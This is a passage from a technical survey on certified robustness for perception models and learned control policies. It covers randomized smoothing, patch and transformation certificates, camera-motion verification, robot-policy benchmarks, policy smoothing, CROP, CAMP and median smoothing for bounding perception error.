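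If the winner has 90 per cent of the vote, the ellipsoid extends 25.6 metres in distance but only 1.28 degrees in heading. A single radius would have to be 1.28, the radius of the largest ball that fits inside. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) therefore proposes an additional measure that takes in the whole region. A large region is useful only if it contains the sensor's error box, so the designer should check that directly. *ANCER* (2021) fits the noise to each input to make the region as large as possible. Because it varies the noise with the input, the method needs the safeguards described earlier for a variable noise level.

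Many sensor specifications give a standard deviation instead of a maximum error. A box of three standard deviations contains 99.7 per cent of Gaussian errors in one sensor, and 99.2 per cent of the joint readings from three independent sensors. At 20 joint readings a second, about one falls outside the box every six seconds. The proof does not cover the controller's output for that reading, although the output may still be correct. A specification describes a sensor that is working normally, so it does not limit the error an attacker can cause by transmitting false navigation signals.

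*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applies smoothing to a moving person's recent positions, which are measured in physical units. In one scenario, a PGD attack moved the forecast of an existing predictor, EqMotion, by more than 2 metres, while the smoothed version's forecast stayed within the certified bound under attack. Replacing the true positions with those from an ordinary detection and tracking system also caused a large error in the unsmoothed forecast. To use such a certificate, a designer would have to measure how large these tracking errors are.

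### What a ball of pixel changes covers

A small ℓ∞ ball describes faint electronic noise well. If the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of one brightness step, practically no value in a 224×224 image moves by 8 steps, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers it. The same noise has an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 does not cover it. At 1024×1024, the ℓ2 length is about 7.

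The ball can also describe direct tampering with the digital image, but its size is then a choice, because no physical constraint keeps an attacker who can write to the image file within 8 steps. The limit makes sense only if a person or a monitoring program would notice a larger change.

Ordinary changes in the scene produce images far outside the ball. Brightening a 224×224 image by a tenth of the full range changes every colour value by 25 steps, for a total ℓ2 distance of 39. A camera movement that shifts a white runway marking by one pixel can change the values along the marking's edge by more than 100 steps. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note that a slight change in camera angle may alter every pixel. A norm ball large enough to include the new image would also include too many unrelated images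 to give a useful guarantee.

### Stickers and dirt

A sticker changes a few pixels by any amount. A 32×32 patch that goes from black to white has an ℓ2 length of 55, so an ℓ2 certificate is no help. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replaced the noise with masks:

1. Hide everything in the image except a vertical band b pixels wide, and classify what remains. Do this once for each of the w columns at which a band can start, letting bands wrap around the edge.
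2. Return the class with the most votes.
3. A patch m pixels wide that starts at column p overlaps a band only if the band starts between columns p − b + 1 and p + m − 1. It can therefore affect at most m + b − 1 votes.
4. In the worst case, every affected vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The label cannot change if the lead is greater than 2(m + b − 1).

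A patch 32 pixels wide can affect 50 votes when the bands are 19 pixels wide, so the leading class must be ahead by more than 100 votes. If two classes share all 224 votes, the leading class needs at least 163. The classifier counts every possible band, so the certificate has no failure rate. The certificate also holds for a patch of any height, so it covers a vertical strip 32 pixels wide but not a long horizontal scratch.

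Levine and Feizi also tried square windows. A 32×32 patch touches 50² = 2,500 of the 50,176 19-pixel-wide windows, or 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of the bands. But a small square contains much less of the image than a band, and bands gave better certified accuracy.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, improved the base classifier. A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into square tiles and can skip those that the mask hides completely. These are their results on ImageNet:

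| Network | Clean | Certified, 32×32 patch | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | 81.8% | – | 0.95 s |
| ResNet-50, 19-pixel bands | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-B, 19-pixel bands | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth 19-pixel band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

The last version takes about 3 milliseconds per image in large batches. A single camera frame may take longer, but a patch certificate for every frame is much more realistic than an ordinary smoothing certificate that needs 100,000 votes.

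The patch size in pixels still has to correspond to a physical object. A sticker that is 8 pixels wide from 20 metres away is 32 pixels wide from 5 metres, so a 32-pixel certificate for a camera on an approaching vehicle covers it only until the vehicle is 5 metres away. The certificate also covers a spot of dirt on the lens if the spot is no wider than 32 pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Two stickers far apart can affect twice as many votes as one, so certifying a prediction against both requires a larger lead in votes.

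### Brightness, contrast and blur

Some disturbances change the whole image but depend on only one or two numbers. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, smooth over those numbers. To certify against changes in brightness, the classifier votes on copies of the image with random brightness shifts. If an attacker adds a shift β, the random shifts are centred on β instead of 0, and the ordinary theorem applies in one dimension:

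|β| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.3 and 95 per cent of the vote, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.49, almost half the full range. On a 224×224 image, the largest such shift has an ℓ2 length of about 190.

The proof works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another setting. Gaussian blur is also resolvable. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, because the squared radii add (9 + 16 = 25).

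Blur can only increase, so noise that takes only positive values gives a larger certificate. Let the squared radius of the random blur follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. If an attacker first adds blur with squared radius a, the probability density at any total blur grows by a factor of at most e^(λa). The share of votes for other classes therefore grows by at most the same factor, and the label is safe if

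e^(λa) · (1 − p_A) < ½.

If this noise has a mean of 1 and the top class wins 90 per cent of the vote, the certificate covers values of *a* up to 1.61. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 1.28.

The table shows some of Li and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images. Without an attack, the ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of the images correctly. The attacks searched for the worst setting in each range.

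| Change | Certified | Same network, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 6 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

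For brightness, the proof covers a large physical change with very little loss of accuracy. But a real camera sensor saturates. A pixel at 0.9 that brightens by 0.3 stops at 1, so darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 rather than 0.9. Because the two shifts no longer cancel, the proof does not apply to saturated parts of an image.

The result for contrast also applies to perfectly uniform haze, which multiplies every colour value by a transmission t and adds (1 − t) times the colour of the haze. With t = 0.8 and haze of brightness 0.9, this reduces contrast by 20 per cent and adds 0.18 to the brightness, which is within the certified range. Real fog becomes thicker with distance, so the far end of a runway fades more than the near end, and no single pair of contrast and brightness values describes it. Gaussian blur does not describe motion blur either. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to more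 complicated transformations, but certified accuracy is lower for non-Gaussian blurs and for pixelation.

### Rotation and the error between samples

Rotating a digital image by 15 degrees twice does not give exactly the same picture as rotating it by 30 degrees once. Rotated pixels fall between the points of the grid, so the software must interpolate their colours, and each rotation adds error. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, smoothed over the angle and offered three ways of dealing with this error. Depending on the method, the guarantee is heuristic, holds for a distribution of images, or holds for the individual image.

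For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues returned to noise on the pixels:

1. Rotate the image to N angles spread evenly over the range.
2. At each angle, run the ordinary smoothing vote and calculate the certified ℓ2 radius. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Calculate an upper bound M on the *interpolation error*, the greatest ℓ2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest sampled one.
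4. If all N votes agree with the original label and M is less than R, every rotation in the range receives that label.

To find M, the program measures the distance at many finer angles, then adds a margin for the gaps between them, using a limit on how fast each pixel can change as the image turns. It takes no votes at the finer angles. On CIFAR-10, this calculation took less than two seconds per image with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer points in each gap. Voting takes much more computation. At 10,000 network passes per angle, 556 angles could require 5.6 million passes, although the program usually stops each vote early.

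The certified classifier did worse under scaling than the ordinary network, which kept 49.8 per cent accuracy under attack. This is probably because standard ImageNet training already crops and resizes images at random, while the certified classifier must also handle heavy pixel noise. An attack is more informative here than for an ℓ∞ ball because scaling has only one parameter, so the attack can test very closely spaced values.

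The certificate also describes rotating an image in software, whereas a camera that physically turns captures new light on its sensor. Li and colleagues allow for differences between the two by adding an ℓ2 change of up to 0.05. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, that changes each pixel by only 0.03 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

### A moving camera

When a camera changes position, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and some objects hide others. A certificate therefore needs a three-dimensional model of the scene. MetaRoom, a dataset of indoor objects, provides a dense map of the room that a program can use to calculate the view from any nearby position. Smoothing over the camera's position achieved 81.7 per cent certified accuracy on MetaRoom for movements of up to 10 centimetres along the depth direction. A robot in an unfamiliar room would not have such a map.

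Deterministic methods have so far worked with much smaller movements. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* places linear bounds on each pixel over a range of camera positions and passes them to an ordinary verifier. This takes less computation than smoothing when the range is small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* included a MetaRoom test with small networks and images of 32×56 pixels. Typical ranges were 0.00025 degrees or 0.01 millimetres (one ten-thousandth of the 10-centimetre range), far less than the vibration of a moving vehicle.

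Camera motion is easier to model for a runway because the surface is nearly flat. A *homography* relates two views of a flat surface exactly, without a map of the scene. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses this relation to bound every pixel over a range of camera positions. A test on a runway classifier revealed practical vulnerabilities to camera motion, which the paper still calls an open problem.

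Objects may also move separately. Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into parts, bound the image of each part over its own range of movement, and combine the parts. If a robot arm's angle is uncertain by 5 degrees, the set has one dimension, however many pixels the arm covers. They tested this on simple simulated scenes such as a pendulum.

### Which disturbances make robots fail

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which the arm handles household objects. On average, the models succeeded on 91 per cent of the original tasks. The table gives the average, lowest and highest success rates across the models under each of seven kinds of change.

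| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 28% | 0.3% | 66.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 31% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Image noise and blur | 51% | 12.2% | 79.4% |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 61% | 31.6% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 61% | 4.4% | 91.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 26.8% | 83.6% |
| Background textures | 68% | 14.5% | 92.5% |

Fei and colleagues describe performance falling from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent under modest changes. Several models fell this far, such as UniVLA, which dropped from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent when the camera moved. Others did better, and OpenVLA-OFT never fell below 37.2 per cent. The score for changes in wording overstates how well the models understand instructions, because on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with no instruction at all.

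Pixel certificates are poorly suited to the two most damaging changes, a new viewpoint and a new starting pose. A new viewpoint moves the image far outside any small pixel ball. A new starting pose also changes which action is correct, so proving that the action stays the same would prove the wrong property.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares random noise with deliberate attacks on the same benchmark. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 96.5 per cent of tasks with clean images and 89.0 per cent with Gaussian noise of 51 brightness steps. Under a ten-step PGD attack limited to 8 brightness steps, it succeeded on 18.2 per cent. A robot that tolerates a noisy camera may therefore still be easy to attack.

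These attacks changed the digital image, and Trinh and colleagues warn that failure under PGD does not show that the same change would work as a printed object. But Levine and Feizi cite a patch that works as a real sticker, and Li and colleagues cite successful attacks on autonomous driving that use brightness and contrast. Trinh and colleagues also added noise directly to the robot's movements, as a rough model of slipping or badly calibrated joints, which a certificate for the camera image doesn't cover either. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in the action values, success fell to 9 per cent or less for all three models tested.

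### Training on the disturbances

*Augmentation* trains a network on randomly altered inputs, and adversarial training can search for the worst settings of the same alterations. Both work for any change that a program can simulate, including fog, glare and camera movement, and neither needs a formula for how two changes combine. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) describes a related method that penalises a robot policy when its action changes between altered views of the same scene.

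More varied training seems to help, but the evidence is mixed. Fei and colleagues credit it for the robustness of two models, π₀ and π₀-fast. When the camera moved, π₀-fast had the highest success rate of all ten models, at 66.4 per cent, but π₀'s was only 15.8 per cent. Extra sensors can matter as much. OpenVLA-OFT, which also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, scored 59.7 per cent in that test, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8 per cent.

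Neither method gives a proof, even for the disturbances used in training. For one or two parameters, a designer can test a fine grid of values and leave only small gaps. This becomes impractical when fog, lighting, camera position and several moving objects all vary together, and the test is only as realistic as the simulation.

| Disturbance | Suitable set | Available certificate | Remaining gap |
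|---|---|---|---|
| Error in speed, distance or angle | Box or ellipsoid in physical units | Interval bounds, complete verification or anisotropic smoothing | Errors beyond the specification, false signals |
| Faint electronic noise, slight digital tampering | Small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball | Interval bounds, Lipschitz networks or smoothing | Stronger noise, larger edits |
| Sticker or spot of dirt | Any change within a patch of stated width | Votes on image bands | Several patches, or one that grows as the camera approaches |
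| Exposure, Gaussian blur | Range of brightness, contrast and blur | Smoothing over these settings | Saturated pixels, motion blur |
| Rotation or zoom | Range of angles or scales | Pixel smoothing at sampled settings | Real optics, heavy computation |
| Camera movement | Range of positions and angles | Camera-motion smoothing, or pixel bounds for small movements or flat scenes | Unmapped scenes, large movements |
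| Fog, glare | Depends on distance and light sources | Uniform haze only, as a change of brightness and contrast | Haze that varies with distance, reflections |
| Different starting pose | Range of physical states | None that requires a constant action | The correct action changes too |

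## Can a guarantee cover a whole run of a learned policy?

A guarantee can cover a whole run of a learned policy, but the best-developed method assumes a limit on the total change an attacker makes during the run. The change it allows per step therefore shrinks as runs get longer. A *policy* is the function a controller uses to choose an action from an observation. Most of the policies discussed here come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to collect more *reward*, a score for how well each step went.

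### Why certificates for single steps do not add up

Suppose a vehicle's controller makes 200 decisions in a run, and each observation has a certificate that no change of length up to ε can alter the action. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, an attacker limited to such changes cannot affect the run. The first action stays the same, so the vehicle reaches the same second state, where the action again stays the same, and so on.

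This argument needs all 200 certificates. If the attacker changes the action at step 50, the vehicle takes a different path, and the certificates for steps 51 to 200 concern observations it may never receive. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of having a certificate, independently of the others, only 13 per cent of runs would have all 200.

Requiring every action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the example of Pong, a video game similar to table tennis. A wrong move matters when the ball is close to the paddle, but hardly at all when it is flying away.

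A further problem for randomised smoothing is that its theorem for single images assumes the attacker's change does not depend on the noise. During a run, the attacker can learn about the noise in earlier observations from the agent's actions. For example, in a run of two steps, the agent might turn left if the first noisy reading is high and right otherwise. The attacker can then raise the second reading after a left turn and lower it after a right turn. Over many runs, the pairs of noisy readings no longer follow a Gaussian distribution, because half of the distribution has been shifted up and the other half down. The proof for single images compares two Gaussian distributions, so it does not cover this attack.

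### Actions, rewards and safe runs

A guarantee on an action shows that the policy's choice stays the same, whether or not that choice was good. A guarantee on total reward allows individual actions to change as long as the run still scores well, usually on average. Neither guarantees safety, which requires the system to stay out of dangerous states throughout the run. If the maximum reward is 200, an average of 190 could mean that every run scores 190, or that one run in 20 crashes immediately and scores 0 while the rest score 200.

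### How policy smoothing works

Kumar and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The policy acts on this one noisy copy without taking a vote, so each decision still needs only one pass through the network. The attacker has a single ℓ2 budget B for the whole run:

√( ‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … ) ≤ B,

where δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to successive observations. With a budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker who spends 0.3 on one step can still spend 0.4 on another. The attacker may choose each change after seeing everything that has happened so far.

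Let p be the probability that a run succeeds with the noise but without an attack. Under any attack within the budget, the run still succeeds with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

This is the formula for the worst-case vote share of a smoothed image classifier, except that p now refers to whole runs. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching the runway without leaving the approach path, so the method can also bound the probability of a safe run.

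With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, a budget of 0.2 gives Φ(2.33 − 1), which guarantees success in 90.8 per cent of runs. If the designer estimates p from 10,000 test runs with 9,900 successes, allowing for sampling error lowers this to just under 90 per cent. But a budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 200 steps allows a change of only 0.2/√200 = 0.014 per step. An attacker who could make a change of 0.2 at every step would need a total budget of 2.83, and the guaranteed success rate would then be practically zero.

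Longer runs make this worse. A three-minute landing approach with 20 decisions a second has 3,600 steps. Covering a change of length 0.5 in every frame would require a budget of 30. Even with p = 0.99, keeping the guaranteed success rate above one half would require σ = 12.9, almost 13 times the range from black to white.

### The adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma

The formula is the same as for a single image because, in the worst case, an attacker gains nothing by adapting. Kumar and colleagues prove this by turning an arbitrary attacker into a very simple one:

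1. If the attacker makes random choices, some fixed set of choices lowers the success probability at least as much as the random ones do on average. It is therefore enough to consider attackers whose changes are determined by what has happened so far.
2. An attacker with budget left over at the last step can spend it there, which cannot raise the worst-case success probability.
3. Consider the last two steps with a change, and hold everything before them fixed. The remaining noise is an ordinary Gaussian cloud, so the worst case is a half-space, as in the proof for images. The probability depends only on the combined length of the two changes and not on their directions.
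4. A single change of that combined length, made at the earlier of the two steps, therefore gives the same worst-case probability.
5. Repeating steps 3 and 4 moves the whole budget back to one coordinate of the first observation. What remains is the one-dimensional calculation for a single image.

The lemma shows that this simple attacker achieves the lowest success probability in the worst combination of game, policy and attacker, but it is not the strongest attacker against a real agent.

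No larger guarantee is possible from p alone. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that the policy wins if the first coordinate of the noisy observation falls below a threshold, which they set so that this happens with probability p. An attacker who raises that coordinate by B lowers the probability to exactly the value in the formula.

### From success to average reward

For tasks with a score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score and combine the results. Suppose an agent earns one point for each step it survives, up to 200. In 90 per cent of noisy runs it survives all 200 steps, and in the rest it fails after 100, so its average score is 190. With σ = 0.2 and a budget of 0.14:

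- The agent always reaches step 100, so the first 100 points are safe if sampling error is ignored.
- It reaches each later step with probability 0.9. Under attack, this is at least Φ(1.28 − 0.71) = 0.72.
- The average score under attack is therefore at least 100 + 72 = 172.

### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two simple control problems and two Atari video games. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, it has to drive a car up a hill. In Freeway, one of the Atari games, it has to cross a busy road. They ran each noisy agent 10,000 times and calculated lower bounds with 95 per cent confidence. The last column is calculated from the times they report for a single run on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

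| Task | Observation | Steps per run | Share of the budget per step, if spread evenly | Time for 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Four positions and speeds | Up to 200 | 1/14 | 22–33 minutes |
| Pong, one round | 84×84 greyscale image | About 100 | 1/10 | 63–77 minutes |
| Freeway | 84×84 greyscale image | 250 | 1/16 | 3.8 hours |
| Mountain Car | Position and speed | Up to 999 | 1/32 | 1.9–2.5 hours |

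Kumar and colleagues also designed an attack that saves its budget by changing an observation only if the resulting action would be much worse than the best one, and by stopping as soon as the change is large enough to cause that action. The attack worked on ordinary agents in all four tasks. In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average under any attack was higher than the ordinary agent's measured average under this one. The researchers do not claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

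The smoothed agents did far better under attack than their guarantees required. The guarantee may be too cautious for these tasks, or the attack may have been too weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on noise that the attacker cannot predict.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 goals. The proof must also hold for games in which one early change ruins every later reward, but the rounds of Pong are nearly independent, so a single change does little damage. To disrupt 25 separate rounds, an attacker would need about five times the budget for one round, but the agent cannot tolerate five times as much noise. The guarantee is therefore much too low for long tasks with loosely connected parts.

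Very rare failures are also difficult to certify. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million runs against a budget equal to σ requires an unattacked failure rate of no more than about one in 230 million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take almost 700 million test runs without a failure. The result would hold for an average over runs like those tested, so it might not apply to the real vehicle if the simulator differs from it.

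### CROP's certificates for actions

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) offers guarantees for single actions as well as total reward. It works with *Q-learning*, in which a network estimates the *value* of each action, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent then picks the action with the highest value.

CROP averages each action's value over many noisy copies of the observation. If the values lie between V_min and V_max, and the two best actions have average values Q₁ and Q₂, the best action cannot change within

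r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹((Q₁ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) − Φ⁻¹((Q₂ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min)) ).

This is the smoothing formula with rescaled values in place of vote shares. With σ = 0.1, values of 8 and 6, and a range from 0 to 10, the radius is 0.029. With a range from −10 to 10, the same values give a radius of 0.022. Nobody knows a network's exact range in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a sample of states and clip any value outside it. Unlike policy smoothing, this method needs many passes through the network for each decision.

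In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell in a regular pattern during the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that training could account for this variation between states.

### CROP's bounds on reward

For total reward, CROP assumes that the attacker can change every observation by up to ε, so over H steps the combined change has a length of at most ε√H. One of its bounds limits how fast the average reward can fall as this length grows. For the agent with an average score of 190, with σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this bound guarantees an average of only 77. Policy smoothing guarantees 172 for the same combined change of 0.14.

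CROP's second bound is much tighter and concerns percentiles. The median score under attack is at least as high as the unattacked score at percentile

Φ( −ε√H/σ ),

which is the 24th percentile in this example. Only 10 per cent of the agent's unattacked runs score below 200, so its median under attack is still 200. The median gives no information about the worst runs, however, and up to half of them could end in a crash without lowering it.

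Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP does not cover attackers who adapt during a run. This objection does not apply to the percentile bound, because the adaptive lemma gives the same formula for an adaptive attacker with a total budget of ε√H.

CROP's third method searches through the possible runs:

1. At each state, calculate how large a change would be needed to make the agent choose its second-best action, its third-best action and so on.
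2. For a given ε, follow every action that the attacker could cause, which produces a tree of possible runs.
3. Take the lowest total reward at the ends of the branches as the guarantee.
4. Raise ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

The search also covers adaptive attackers, because it includes every action they could cause. It bounds the worst run rather than the average, but the bound holds only if each action has a predictable result, which is not true of a vehicle in gusty wind. The tree can also become enormous. If the attacker could choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there could be a million runs to check. Wu and colleagues reduce the work by cutting off branches that cannot change the result and storing results for reuse. For Pong, the search still gave useful guarantees only at low noise levels and for small changes.

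### Later work on certifying reward

Mu and colleagues bound the average reward by solving a convex optimisation problem, which computers can do efficiently. They measure how much an attack can change the noisy runs, then look for the lowest average reward consistent with that change. They use 1,000 runs to choose the bound's settings and another 10,000 to calculate the bound.

They report higher guarantees than policy smoothing for larger ℓ2 budgets, especially on Freeway, although the advantage shrank at higher noise levels. On Cartpole, their calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039. They attribute the improvement to using the total reward without dividing it into thresholds.

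This explanation is doubtful. In the one-step game described earlier, the reward could fall gradually as the noisy coordinate rises, and the policy-smoothing bound would then be exact for every threshold at once. So no valid method can guarantee a higher average reward given the same distribution of unattacked rewards. If both sets of results are valid, the difference must come from using too few thresholds or from the allowance for sampling error.

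Mu and colleagues also certify against changes bounded in the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Policy smoothing with Gaussian noise already covers these, because a change's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ1 norm.

The most distinctive extension covers an attacker who replaces some of the agent's actions. As a defence, the agent takes the worst action with a set probability, both in training and in use. A designer can then bound the average reward for a given number of replaced actions. In Cartpole, raising this probability made the agent more robust, but few designers would want an aircraft to take bad actions deliberately.

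### CAMP

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, try to raise the guarantee by changing the training. Policy smoothing normally trains the agent on noisy observations, which helps it cope with noise but does not directly increase the radius. CAMP, short for Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy, adds a penalty when the values of the two best actions are too close:

λ · max(0, η − (Q₁ − Q₂)),

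where η is the desired gap and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A wider gap makes it harder for an attacker to change the action at that step.

Adding this penalty directly to Q-learning made the network overestimate the values of its actions. CAMP therefore uses two networks:

1. A reference network learns the values from noisy observations in the usual way.
2. The main network learns to imitate the reference network's choice of action, without having to match its values.
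3. The penalty applies only to the main network, and only where the reference network confirms that the preferred action is better.
4. After training, the designer certifies the main network with ordinary policy smoothing, using 10,000 runs.

The largest improvement was on a version of Cartpole in which the agent sees the five most recent observations. With σ = 0.4, CAMP doubled the guaranteed average reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also did clearly better than ordinary noise training on Highway, a driving simulation in which the agent sees the positions and speeds of nearby cars. The gains were smaller on Atari games, where the observations are images.

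CAMP took about twice as long to train in most cases. The rewards below are for agents trained without noise, and the training times are for high noise levels on H100 graphics cards.

| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, CAMP | Hours, noise training | Hours, CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one observation | 199.94 | 200.00 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Cartpole, five observations | 199.50 | 195.81 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
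| Pong, one round | 0.90 | 0.91 | 12.73 | 27.91 |
| Freeway | 4.00 | 4.00 | 14.60 | 29.75 |
| Highway | – | – | 7.00 | 13.78 |
| Bank Heist | – | – | 19.63 | 20.11 |

Wang and colleagues also attacked the agents with PGD and one attack from AutoAttack. In most tests, CAMP agents kept a higher reward than agents with ordinary noise training. On Highway, the agents with ordinary noise training lost much of their reward at attack budgets of 0.4 or more, while CAMP agents trained with noise were hardly affected.

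The guarantees still cover only very small changes to images. In Pong, CAMP's advantage was clearest for budgets of up to 0.25. An attacker who spreads all of that evenly over one 84×84 frame can change each pixel by only three quarters of a brightness step. Even in Cartpole, some of CAMP's decisions were extremely close. Over 10,000 runs, the smallest gap between the two best actions was never more than about 0.0002. A tiny change could therefore alter the action at some moments, though the run might succeed anyway. CAMP also works only with a fixed list of actions, so it cannot train a controller that sets a continuous steering angle.

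### Adversarially trained policies

As with image classifiers, the appeal of adversarial training for policies is that the finished agent acts without added noise and needs one pass per decision. *State-adversarial training* adds a term to the usual learning objective that encourages the best action to stay the same when an attacker changes the observation. Wu and colleagues tested one version that searches for harmful changes with PGD and another that bounds their effect with a convex relaxation. They also tested RadialRL, which includes an upper bound on the loss under attack and so resembles certified training.

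Another approach, from 2021 and cited by Kumar and colleagues, trains the policy together with a learned attacker. They take turns: the attacker learns which changes reduce the total reward while the policy stays fixed, and then the policy learns to resist them. The attacker can plan ahead, for example by making several small changes that seem harmless but gradually steer a car towards a wall, whereas PGD on a single observation looks only for an immediate mistake. As with image classifiers, this training gives no guarantee.

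CROP compares nine training methods. RadialRL had the largest certified radii on Freeway, and state-adversarial training with the convex relaxation had the largest on Pong. On Freeway, raising the noise level steadily improved the guarantees for these methods, but hardly helped agents with standard training, noise training or an older form of adversarial training. Some agents performed equally well under PGD attacks but had very different guarantees, so testing with attacks alone would not have distinguished them. The best results came from robust training followed by smoothing.

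Robot policies that work from camera images and written instructions are much larger than these game-playing agents. The evidence on training them to be robust is still mixed, as the LIBERO-Plus tests showed. Policy smoothing would add little protection to one of these models as it stands. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 89 per cent of tasks with noise of σ = 0.2. If the noise were fresh for every frame, the formula would guarantee a success rate above one half only for budgets below 0.25 over the entire run. The PGD attack in the same tests could make a change of length 12.2 to a single 224×224 frame, about 50 times that budget.

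### When the noise costs too much

A guarantee from policy smoothing applies only if the deployed agent acts on noisy observations. The guarantee also fails if the agent redraws the noise until its network is confident, for the same reason that guarantees fail for the filtered votes Khilji and colleagues studied.

In a 2026 study of multi-agent path-finding, in which several agents must reach their destinations without colliding, smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed policy, which the certificate does not cover. The smoothed policy would have given only weak protection anyway, because under the policy-smoothing formula a 65 per cent success rate without an attack guarantees a success rate of only 27 per cent against an attack with a budget of 0.10 for the whole run.

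## When does a bound on perception error keep a physical system safe?

A bound on perception error keeps a system safe if the controller can tolerate errors of that size in every state the system might reach. A proof has four steps:

1. Choose a set of possible changes to the sensor input, such as all image changes up to a certain ℓ2 length.
2. Show that under every change in the set, the network's estimate of the vehicle's position is wrong by at most ε.
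3. Show that if every estimate is wrong by at most ε, the vehicle stays within some distance of its intended path.
4. Check that no state within that distance is unsafe.

Policy smoothing's guarantee covers a limited total change by the attacker over a whole run, so it covers less change per step as runs get longer. A safety proof based on a bound on perception error covers attacks that alter every observation, and it can hold for runs of any length because the controller keeps correcting the vehicle's course. However, this proof requires a reliable model of how the vehicle moves.

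### How far can an attack move an estimate?

A position estimate is a number, so it can't be chosen by a simple vote across noisy copies of an image. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses *median smoothing*, which returns the middle estimate from those copies. The paper explains that averaging the estimates gives a weak guarantee. One extreme estimate can pull the average a long way, so the bound depends on the largest and smallest values the network could ever output.

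The proof reuses the smoothing theorem for classifiers. Whether an estimate falls below a given threshold is a yes-or-no question, so the theorem limits how much an attack can change the probability of a "yes". The median is the threshold at which this probability is one half. After a change of length up to r, the new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the original noisy estimates:

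Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ).

If r is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose a network estimates a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and its noisy estimates have a median of 2.0 metres, a 31st percentile of 1.8 and a 69th percentile of 2.3. No change to the input of length up to r can move the median below 1.8 or above 2.3 metres. If the network can output anything from −50 to 50 metres and the average estimate is also 2.0, the average is guaranteed only to stay between −17.4 and 20.9 metres.

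The program has to estimate the percentiles from a sample, so it must allow for sampling error. With 1,000 noisy copies and a failure rate of 0.001, it would take about the 264th smallest estimate as the lower limit instead of the 309th. The controller also acts on the median of a finite sample, so the designer has to add a small allowance for the error in that median.

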